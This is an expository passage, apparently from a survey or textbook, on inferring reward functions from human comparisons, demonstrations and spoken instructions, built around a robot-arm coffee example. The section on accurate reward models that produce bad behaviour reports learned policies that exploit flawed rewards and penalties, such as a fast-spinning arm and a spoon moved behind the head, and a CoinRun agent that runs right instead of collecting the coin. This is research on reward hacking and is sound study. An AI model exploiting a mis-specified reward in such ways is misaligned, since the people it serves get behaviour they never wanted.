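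Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated settings: a simple mathematical system, a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and an arm that reaches among obstacles. For each of 100 randomly chosen reward functions, they measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones after each question. Learning was faster with information gain in all four settings, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Adding an "about equal" option improved volume removal, because a pair of identical trajectories no longer got the top score, but information gain still did better.

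They also tested both methods on people, 15 in the car and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half from each method, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also watched one trajectory based on each method's learned weights and significantly preferred the one from information gain. The samples are small, but the results agree with the simulations.

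Both methods choose one question at a time because planning the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. Bıyık and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the list of possible questions is finite. It implies that picking the most informative question each time gathers at least 95 percent as much information as the best possible sequence, but with about three times as many questions.

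The learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It gives each question a penalty in bits for the person's time, subtracts that from the expected information gain, and stops when no question has a positive result. Suppose the penalty for a question at the desk is 0.2 bits, and the person has already preferred C to D and A to D. The probability of the intended weights is now 94 percent, and the most useful remaining question is expected to add only 0.11 bits, so the learner stops.

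All of this depends on the assumed model of the person. If someone is much less reliable than the model predicts, or finds different questions hard from those it predicts, the learner will overrate some questions and stop too early. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder method that doesn't compute information gain. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

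### What an answer leaves out

Even the best pair in the table yields only 0.41 bits, out of a maximum of one bit for a two-way answer, because the person might make a mistake. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls learning from comparisons very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many variables from yes-or-no answers. Even an unlimited number of perfectly reliable answers would determine only how the trajectories rank.

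The answer also doesn't show why the person made the choice. Path D has two more steps near the person than A and is one step longer, so they could prefer A because it keeps more distance from them or because it is faster. Someone who cares only about length, with a weight of −1 per step, would also choose A 73 percent of the time. Comparing C with D helps separate these explanations. C is four steps longer than D, so a person who prefers C can't be trying to save time, but they could still be protecting either the laptop or themselves.

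A learner can reduce this ambiguity by showing pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost function that favours such pairs because people may find them easier to interpret. This function requires a list of features, which a neural network that learns from images doesn't have. The learner can also let people add a comment naming what mattered.

An answer also doesn't show which moment decided it. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the sum of the rewards in each segment, so it doesn't distinguish whether the person disliked D's first step over the laptop or its last step beside them. The reward model has to learn this from what many preferred clips have in common. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by its return, but they may instead judge how good the agent's decisions were.

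Shorter clips would make the decisive moment easier to locate, but people need context to judge what they see. Christiano and colleagues found that reward models trained on comparisons of single frames did much worse on the robot tasks than those trained on comparisons of the same number of clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time rose in proportion to clip length.

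### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

A person's choice between two trajectories doesn't include the reason for it, so a reward model can predict choices well using a feature unrelated to what the person wants. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied this systematically in simulation. In one of its three main tasks, a simple two-jointed arm had to reach a target. In the other two, an assistive robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on the person's arm.

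Each task had a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on it and varied how often the expert took random actions, from never to always, which gave 324 trajectories ranging from excellent to useless. They used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs without error, and fitted a neural network to the labels. They trained a new policy on the learned reward and measured how often it succeeded. They also tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

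| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues found that their learned rewards gave the failed policies higher scores than the successful ones. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful policy scored 3.4. The fault was therefore in the reward and not in the training of the policies. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a case where the reward is fine but the training goes wrong, in a game called CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so the agent can learn to run to the right instead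 of going for the coin.

The failed reaching policy folds its arm and spins very fast. In the training trajectories, good performance came with slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive value. No training trajectory contained similar spinning, and at such speeds the small value added up to a huge reward. For the feeding robot, nearly all of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the mouth. That distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and becomes negative behind it, so a policy trained on this reward moves the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

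The same problem can occur on a smaller scale in the desk example. Suppose every pair in the data either includes path B or consists of A and C. The intended and rival weights agree on which path is better in all of these pairs, so both have 100 percent accuracy, and testing on more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish them. The difference appears only when the arm moves to the other room and takes path F, next to the person, instead of path E. High accuracy on held-out comparisons shows that the reward model works on trajectories like those in the data, but training a policy on that model tends to produce trajectories unlike them.

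Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles. This greatly improved performance on the reaching task but didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 percent for feeding, but only from 0 to about 1 percent for scratching. Larger networks didn't reliably help.

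A simulated user who followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 mislabelled about 3 percent of the pairs. The resulting policies did far worse than with perfect answers, but the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was as high or higher, which made the harm hard to detect.

Hiding something the person cared about from the reward model did even more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and it succeeded only 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn the goal without that information.

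A program produced all the labels in these experiments, so the study doesn't measure how often the problem occurs with real people, but it does show that the problem can arise even when every answer is correct. The main experiments also collected all the comparisons before training the policy, which is what led to the endless rallies in Pong. In the full loop, clips of a spinning arm would soon reach the person, who could reject them. Tien and colleagues suggest such continued questioning as a possible remedy. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, but this made performance worse because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too.

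One exception, a task where a simulated robot has to run, helps to show when comparisons are enough. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward was roughly right. Scratching an itch, by contrast, requires the right combination of contact, movement and limited force. The reward model's inputs contained all the information needed to learn this combination, but the model failed to learn it until the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had taken place.

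Chen and colleagues try to reduce the confusion using a fixed collection of trajectories. Their method chooses which pairs to ask about based on the reward model's uncertainty and the transitivity of preferences. Transitivity means that someone who prefers B to C and C to A will also prefer B to A, so a few answers can imply others. They report that the method reduces the confusion on a small benchmark they built for the purpose. The method still can't help if no trajectory in the collection separates the intended reward from its rival.

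### Language models and general robot rewards

Comparisons are now a standard way to train language models. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons as central to it. The risk of misleading features also applies to language models. Chen and colleagues frame their work as a study of RLHF, and Tien and colleagues include language models among the systems in which researchers had already noticed unintended behaviour.

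In robotics, a reward model has usually covered a single task, so each new task requires new comparisons. Liang and colleagues trained one model, Robometer, to score videos of many robots doing many tasks. They built it from a 4-billion-parameter model that already handles images and text. Robometer takes an instruction and a video and estimates after each frame how much of the task is complete. This estimate serves as the reward. The training data contain over one million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts.

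Earlier general reward models learned only from progress labels. These are easy to produce for a successful demonstration, where progress can rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Failed attempts are harder to label because progress may rise and fall several times. Comparisons solve this problem because a failure can be ranked below a success without being given a score. Robometer therefore learns both to estimate progress and to predict which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better.

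People didn't judge these pairs. Liang and colleagues generated the answers automatically in three ways:

- They paired a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- They paired videos of two different tasks and marked the one that matched the instruction as better.
- They took a successful video and played part of it backwards, so that the robot seemed to undo its own work.

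They also cut every video in a pair to eight frames to stop the model from treating length as a sign of quality, the kind of shortcut that Tien and colleagues warned about.

Robometer's developers collected 976 new trajectories at three institutions and tested whether the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier model. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the data, and to 0.64 with them. Comparisons therefore account for much of the improvement, even though they don't define the reward directly as they do in Christiano and colleagues' method.

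Better rankings also led to better robot policies. Liang and colleagues took an existing policy that succeeded at a task 20 percent of the time and trained it further with Robometer's rewards. After at most 45 minutes, it succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when trained with the earlier reward model. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20 to 70 percent, while the earlier model did not improve it. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 85 and 55 percent correspond to 17 and 11 successes. The earlier model often gave its highest score to the wrong action, such as picking up the wrong object.

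Liang and colleagues note that Robometer relies on visual information and has no direct access to contact forces or grip firmness, so it may miss a failure until the effects become visible. They also note that it may not recognise rare kinds of failure that its data don't cover. Its automatic comparisons measure only whether a robot completes the task. Videos of the arm delivering the mug along path A and path B would both count as successes, and nothing in the training would teach the model that this person wants coffee kept away from the laptop.

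## Demonstrations

When a person guides the arm along path B by hand, they show it a good way to do the task. A comparison of two clips does this only if one of the clips is already good. A program can copy the person's recorded actions, or it can infer a reward function from them and use that to work out its own actions.

### Copying actions and inferring a reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of copying, trains a program to predict which action the person took in each recorded state. It needs no reward function or planning, and it can work well while the robot stays in situations like the recorded ones. The recordings give the program little information about how to act in other situations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) illustrates this with a basic version of cloning that repeats the expert's action in every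 state the expert visited and picks actions at random in all others. In a new environment, this can produce meaningless behaviour.

Abbeel and Ng tested almost the same rule on a simulated 128-by-128 grid, where 30 percent of the agent's moves failed and became random. Their own method inferred a reward weight for each of 64 regions of the grid, and it needed far fewer demonstrations than the rule did to approach the expert's performance. They also note that replaying a driver's route on a highway can't work, because the traffic is different each time.

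In the desk example, suppose someone moves the laptop under path B. An arm that copies the recorded joint movements would now carry coffee over the keyboard. A reward function that subtracts 2 points for each step above the laptop still applies, and the arm can use it to search for another path. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, probably makes a learned policy unusable but leaves the reward function valid.

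This advantage depends on having learned the right reward. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a car that learns from drivers recorded on a closed test track and must then drive in city streets. It traces the car's mistakes in the new setting to errors in the learner's knowledge of how the new environment responds to actions and in the reward it estimated in the old one. The rival weights are a wrongly estimated reward that works at the original desk but not in the next room.

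### Why a reward of zero explains everything

In 2000, Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the environment has a finite list of states. Let $a_1$ be the expert's action in each state and $a$ any other action. The tables $P_{a_1}$ and $P_a$ list the probabilities that these actions lead from one state to another, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R$ lists one reward per state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their result: the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action,

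$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

The right-hand part, $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, is the value of each state: the discounted return from there if the agent follows the expert's policy. The left-hand part compares where the two actions lead. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the expert's action leads to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

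If every reward is zero, every state has a value of zero and the condition holds for any policy. In a task that never ends, the condition also holds for any policy when the reward is constant, because every policy collects the same amount.

At the desk, where the learner compares whole paths, a demonstration of B imposes three inequalities. The last three columns give the value of each inequality's left side under each reward.

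| B is at least as good as | Inequality | Intended weights | Rival weights | All zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $-3w_L + 2w_P + 2w_S \ge 0$ | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| C | $2w_P - 3w_S \ge 0$ | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| D | $-3w_L + w_S \ge 0$ | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Ng and Russell added two preferences to choose among the rewards that meet the condition. The first was for a large gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, which counts against a reward of zero everywhere because it leaves no gap. The second was for small rewards, with zeros in most states. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, efficiently finds the reward that best fits both preferences.

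However, neither preference is evidence of what the person wants. Both favour the rival weights when applied to the four paths. B beats the next best path by 2.5 points under the rival weights, compared with 2 under the intended ones, and the absolute values of the rival weights add up to 2.5 instead of 3.5.

### Matching the demonstrator's feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to match an expert's performance without identifying the expert's reward. If the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy depends only on its average feature totals, which they call feature expectations:

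$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

If the totals of a learned policy lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals $\mu_E$, then for any weight vector of length 1 or less,

$$|w^\top \mu(\pi) - w^\top \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The two returns are therefore close under every such reward, including the intended one. To find a policy with the right totals, the algorithm repeats three steps:

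1. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin.
2. If the margin is at most ε, it stops.
3. Otherwise it works out the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and returns to the first step.

Suppose the algorithm starts with path A at the desk. B has three fewer steps above the laptop, has two more near the person and is two steps longer, so the first weights are proportional to −3, +2 and +2. These weights reward length, and the best path under them is C. The algorithm then looks for weights under which B outscores both A and C by as much as possible, and finds roughly −0.52, +0.79 and −0.31. The best path is now B, which matches the demonstration exactly, so the algorithm stops.

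The policy is perfect at this desk, but the weights reward the arm for staying near the person. With these weights, the arm would take path F in the next room. This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which covers the policy's performance but not the weights.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests its method in a driving simulator, where one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the careful style, the driver never hit another car and spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane. The learned policy also spent 60 percent of the time there and was in collision 0.01 percent of the time. In the aggressive style, the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 12 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the learned policy. The learned reward function gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the careful style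 and +0.23 for the aggressive one.

Other weights were less informative. The careful driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the learned weights for the two lanes were 0.0078 and 0.0077. The researchers also chose each policy by inspecting the candidates from 30 rounds of the algorithm, so the result depended partly on their judgement.

Imperfect demonstrations cause a further problem. Suppose the person shows path B nine times and path C, a mistake, once. No single path has the average totals of these ten runs, but the arm can match them by taking B 90 percent of the time and C 10 percent, which reproduces the mistake. In larger problems, many mixtures of policies can have the same totals, and the method does not determine which one to use.

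### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stopped looking for a single answer. Their learner gives every candidate reward a probability and updates it with each recorded action. The model of the expert is

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s, a, R)\big),$$

where $Q^*(s, a, R)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and α plays the role of β. If the expert follows the same policy throughout, the probability of a whole recording is the product over its steps, and Bayes' rule gives

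$$P(R \mid \text{recording}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The learner doesn't need the expert's complete policy, and the expert may make mistakes. A reward of zero is also no longer a special case, because it makes all actions equally likely. In the desk example, the whole-path version of this model gives a demonstration of B a probability of 25 percent under zero reward, compared with 84 percent under the intended weights.

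The prior $P(R)$ can include other knowledge. If most states probably don't matter, the designer can choose a prior that favours rewards close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir show that under one such prior, the Laplace distribution, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward, provided that the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. In the desk example, a designer who is certain that nobody wants hot coffee near them could give positive person weights a probability of zero, which would rule out the rival reward before any demonstration.

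The learner still has to choose a policy based on its beliefs, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward has the lowest expected loss. After one demonstration of B, the intended weights have a 49 percent probability and the rival weights 51 percent, so the average weights are −1.49, +0.27 and −0.74. With these weights, path E in the next room returns −3.0 and path F returns −2.6, so the arm takes F. This is the right decision given those beliefs, because the expected loss is 1.5 points for F and 1.8 for E.

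With β = 1, a person giving a demonstration in the next room would show E with a probability of 95 percent under the intended weights and 3 percent under the rival ones. Seeing E would therefore raise the probability of the intended weights from 49 to 97 percent.

In larger problems, no simple formula gives the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves at random through neighbouring reward functions and spends more time on the more probable ones. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated imperfect experts, its estimates were closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less return.

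The main drawback of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the amount of computation it needs. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the basic method has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, and there may be thousands of candidates. The paper presents a sampler with much simpler steps, which scales better than PolicyWalk and also handles continuous states.

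### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching feature totals and removed the ambiguity about mixtures. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated totals, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no trajectory more than the totals require. If actions have predictable outcomes, that distribution is

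$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi')).$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice among all trajectories, with β = 1. Under this formula, an imperfect demonstration is less probable than an optimal one. Earlier margin methods had difficulty when no reward made the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than every alternative.

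The formula also differs from Ramachandran and Amir's, which treats each action as a separate choice. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. An action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In an action-by-action model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

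Training looks for the weights that give the demonstrations the highest probability. The gradient, which shows how to change each weight to raise that probability, is

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde{\phi} - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w)\, \phi(\xi),$$

where $\tilde{\phi}$ is the average of the demonstrated feature totals. The gradient is thus the demonstrated totals minus the totals that the current weights predict. If those weights predict more steps above the laptop than the person showed, the laptop weight goes down. At the best weights the two sets of totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

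Suppose all three weights at the desk start at zero. The four paths are then equally likely, and the model predicts an average of 1.5 steps above the laptop, 1 step near the person and 6 steps in total. Path B has 0, 2 and 6. The gradient is therefore −1.5 for the laptop, +1 for the person and 0 for length, so the first update gives the person weight the wrong sign. If B is the only demonstration, the weights also never converge, because larger weights always make B slightly more probable. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

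A few lapses by the demonstrator can correct the sign of the person weight. Nine runs along B and one along C average 0 steps above the laptop, 1.8 near the person and 6.3 in total. The expected values under the rival weights are 0.27, 1.91 and 5.98, so the gradient at those weights is −0.27, −0.11 and +0.32, and the person weight falls. Someone who liked having the arm close by would choose C only 3 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent under the intended weights.

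Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route with 22 features, including miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. They trained several models on a fifth of the usable trips, then used each model to predict the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

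| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action (lowest-cost route) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the other models was statistically significant, but only about one percentage point of distance over the next-best model. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already gave 72 percent. The test measured how well the weights predict drivers' routes, which is weaker evidence that they capture what the drivers wanted.

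Ziebart and colleagues had to assume that randomness in the outcomes of actions hardly affects behaviour. A later version of their method, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random outcomes correctly by making each action depend only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

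### The sum over all trajectories

The difficult part of the maximum-entropy formula is $Z(w)$, which is a sum over every possible trajectory. The driving simulator had five actions and recorded 1,200 time steps in two minutes. If the driver can choose a new action at each step, there are $5^{1200}$ possible action sequences, a number with 839 digits.

Ziebart and colleagues work through the states twice instead of listing every trajectory. A backward pass from the end calculates the total weight of all the ways to continue from each state. A forward pass then uses these totals to calculate how often the agent visits each state. Trajectories that meet in the same state share the rest of the calculation, so the work grows with the number of states and steps instead of the number of trajectories. For the taxis, Ziebart and colleagues saved further time by considering only reasonably good routes.

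This requires listing every state and knowing the probability of each outcome of every action. A robot arm with continuous joint angles, or one that sees through a camera, has too many states to list. Jeon and colleagues mention several approximations. Some replace the reward near the demonstration with a simpler curve whose sum has a known formula, and others estimate the sum from a sample of trajectories.

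Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, takes the sampling approach and uses a neural network for the reward. If a policy produces trajectory $\xi_j$ with probability $q(\xi_j)$, then $M$ sampled trajectories give the estimate

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(R(\xi_j))}{q(\xi_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is poor if the sample misses the trajectories that contribute most. Under the intended weights at the desk, B alone accounts for 84 percent of the sum. Guided cost learning therefore trains the sampling policy on the current reward, so that it mostly samples high-reward trajectories. Those samples improve the next estimate of the reward, which then improves the policy.

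Adversarial IRL, introduced by Justin Fu and colleagues in 2017, turns the problem into telling two kinds of data apart. A network called a discriminator looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from a demonstration and not from the current policy π:

$$D(s, a, s') = \frac{\exp f(s, a, s')}{\exp f(s, a, s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s, a, s') = g(s, a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

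Here $s'$ is the next state. The policy trains on the discriminator's output and learns to produce steps that resemble demonstrations, while the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's steps from demonstrated ones. The denominator has only two terms, so it doesn't require a sum over all trajectories.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the design to adversarial imitation learning, which uses a discriminator to train a policy, and potential-based shaping, which explains the terms with $h$. These terms don't change which policy is best, but they can make the learned reward depend on one particular environment. The method gives them a separate part of the network to try to keep $g$ usable as a reward in other environments.

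*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a distribution of possible rewards and returns, so the policy can take risk into account. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, its policy scored 11,239 ± 539. The benchmark mainly rewards forward speed, so this score shows that the learned reward produces fast running, but it is not evidence that the reward would transfer to another body or surface. The paper does not claim that the method recovers the one true reward.

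Most IRL methods alternate between improving the reward and improving the policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward once, at the final stage. In a simulated maze and a simulated kitchen, policies trained on that reward achieved the best or nearly the best results in most settings. For two harder manipulation tasks, the paper tests only whether the reward could separate good trajectories from bad ones. A reward can pass that kind of test and still produce bad behaviour, as it did with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments.

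### What one demonstration leaves open

A demonstration of B rules out more rewards than any single comparison because it imposes three inequalities at once. Finding the best of four paths by comparison alone takes at least three answers. With a thousand possible paths, one demonstration would impose 999 inequalities, although many would overlap.

Demonstrations can also include habits that nobody thought to describe. For example, based on taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues' model added a penalty of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which disfavours routes made up of many short roads.

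The learner can pick up such a habit only if its features can express it. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot task similar to the one at the desk, where the arm had to hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics. The learner had about 95 yes-or-no features, including distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper and whether an object was electronic. With so many features, many different reward functions can satisfy the inequalities that a demonstration provides.

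Even with only three features, one demonstration leaves much of the reward function uncertain. Suppose the learner already knows that each step of length carries a penalty of 1 point. The demonstration of B then shows that the penalty for a step near the person is at most 1.5 points, since otherwise C would be better. It sets no lower limit, so the true penalty could be 0.5 points, or the step could even be a benefit. For a step above the laptop, the demonstration sets a minimum penalty but no maximum. The learner can't tell whether A is slightly or much worse than B, because the demonstrator never took A.

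B is slightly more probable under the rival weights than under the intended ones, so each repeated demonstration of B makes this learner more confident in the wrong reward, even if the teacher never makes a mistake. Ten demonstrations of B lower the probability of the intended weights from 50 to 37 percent.

A recorded demonstration doesn't show which features the person was paying attention to. Standard IRL gives all demonstrations the same weight as evidence. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, so a demonstration can be strong evidence about one feature, such as the laptop, and weak evidence about another, such as the distance to the person.

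### What the demonstrator cannot do

Suppose there is also a path G, which is as long as B but avoids both the laptop and the person. G requires the arm to turn two joints at once in a way that nobody can guide by hand, so the person can demonstrate only B, even though G has a higher return under the intended weights (−6 versus −7).

An arm that copies the person, or matches their feature totals, will take B. One advantage of learning a reward is that, with the intended weights, the arm can find G by itself and do better than the person.

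But the same physical limit can prevent the arm from learning those weights. If the learner assumes that the person could have shown G, the demonstration adds the inequality $2w_P \ge 0$, which means that steps near the person are neutral or rewarded, and the intended weights violate this inequality. With β = 1, adding G to the assumed choice set lowers the probability of B from 84 to 26 percent under the intended weights, but only from 88 to 79 percent under the rival weights. One demonstration of B then reduces the probability of the intended weights from 50 to 24 percent.

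Some methods are designed for imperfect demonstrators. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes one whose main signal is a ranking of demonstrations of varying quality, so it doesn't have to assume that any of them is optimal. A ranking can show in which direction behaviour improves, even if nobody has demonstrated the best behaviour.

A comparison can also avoid the physical limit, because the person only has to recognise the better path. At the desk, the arm could perform G itself. If the person then chooses G over B, the probability of the intended weights rises from 24 to 67 percent.

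## Verbal instructions

Although nobody can guide the arm along path G by hand, anyone can ask for it by saying "go round the laptop, and stay away from me too". The speaker doesn't have to be able to do the task, and the robot doesn't have to perform two versions of it first for comparison. The speaker can also mention things that aren't in the room, such as a laptop that someone may put down tomorrow. But the learner has to interpret the words before it can use them as evidence about the reward.

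Researchers have inferred rewards from verbal instructions in three ways. Some treat a sentence as a choice among the things the person could have said, and apply Bayes' rule to infer the reward. Others train a neural network to output a reward from a sentence and an observation. The newest approach is to give the sentence to a large language model, which either evaluates the agent's behaviour or writes the reward function as a program.

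### Why this sentence and not another

"Keep away from the laptop" fits paths B and C. A literal listener treats the two paths as equally good and picks one at random. If it also infers the reward, it can conclude only that the person's best path is B or C. The intended and rival weights both rank B first, so a literal reading leaves the probability of each at 50 percent.

Interpreting an instruction literally can also lead to behavior far from what the speaker wanted. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot can obey by never moving. A pragmatic listener would consider that a person who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so.

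The same inference applies to the desk example. Suppose standing still is a third way to keep away from the laptop, and the person could also have said "don't move". With the delivery reward of 8 used earlier, someone who wants the coffee gets an average return of 0 from either sentence. Someone who doesn't want it gets −5.3 from "keep away from the laptop" and 0 from "don't move", so with β = 1 they would say "don't move" about 200 times as often. Hearing "keep away from the laptop" is therefore strong evidence that the person wants the coffee, even though the sentence doesn't mention coffee.

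Cognitive scientists model this kind of reasoning with the rational speech acts framework. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, build on it and set it out in three steps. If $u$ is the utterance and $m$ is what the speaker might mean, then

$$P_{\text{literal}}(m \mid u) \propto \mathcal{L}(u, m),$$
$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, U(u, m)\big),$$
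$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(m \mid u) \propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u \mid m)\, P(m).$$

The dictionary $\mathcal{L}$ is 1 when the words are true of $m$ and 0 otherwise. The speaker picks words with high usefulness $U$, which usually measures how well a literal listener would recover $m$. The pragmatic listener then infers the meaning from the speaker's choice of words. For example, "I ate some of the cookies" is literally true even if the speaker ate all of them. But a speaker who had eaten them all could have said so more precisely, so the listener concludes that some are left.

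Jeon and colleagues point out that their choice formula, applied to language, is equivalent to this framework. In the desk example, the usefulness of a sentence is the average return of the paths that fit it. In the table, the person chooses among four possible sentences with β = 1, and the intended and rival weights start out equally probable.

| Sentence | Paths that fit | Average return, intended | Average return, rival | Chance of saying it, intended | Chance of saying it, rival | Probability of intended weights afterwards |
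|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep away from the laptop" | B, C | −8 | −2.75 | 63% | 35% | 65% |
| "Stay close to the person" | B, D | −9.5 | −2.25 | 14% | 57% | 20% |
| "Keep away from the person" | A, C | −9.5 | −4.75 | 14% | 5% | 75% |
| "Take the shortest path" | A | −10 | −5 | 9% | 4% | 70% |

The instruction "keep away from the laptop" raises the probability of the intended weights to 65 percent, whereas a demonstration of B lowered it to 49 percent. The instruction is better evidence here, even though it allows two paths, because someone with the rival weights would more often have said "stay close to the person".

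This inference depends heavily on the list of alternatives, and a gap in the list can reverse the conclusion, just as a wrong choice set can with demonstrations. If the learner leaves "stay close to the person" off the list, the same request has a probability of 74 percent under the intended weights and 81 percent under the rival ones. Hearing the request then lowers the probability of the intended weights to 48 percent.

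### Asking for an action or describing what matters

The desk calculation assumes that people choose their words only for the paths those words lead to. It therefore predicts that someone with the intended weights would say "stay close to the person" 14 percent of the time, because path B fits that request. Real people who dislike having hot coffee near them would rarely say this, because their words also describe what they care about.

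Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) modelled both purposes in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. In their example, a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. A learner that looks only at the chosen flight might infer that the traveller prefers expensive flights. But the traveller said "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive flight", which suggests that the airline mattered more and that they may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal.

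In the model, a speaker with reward $R$ chooses the utterance $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid R) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid R) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid R).$$

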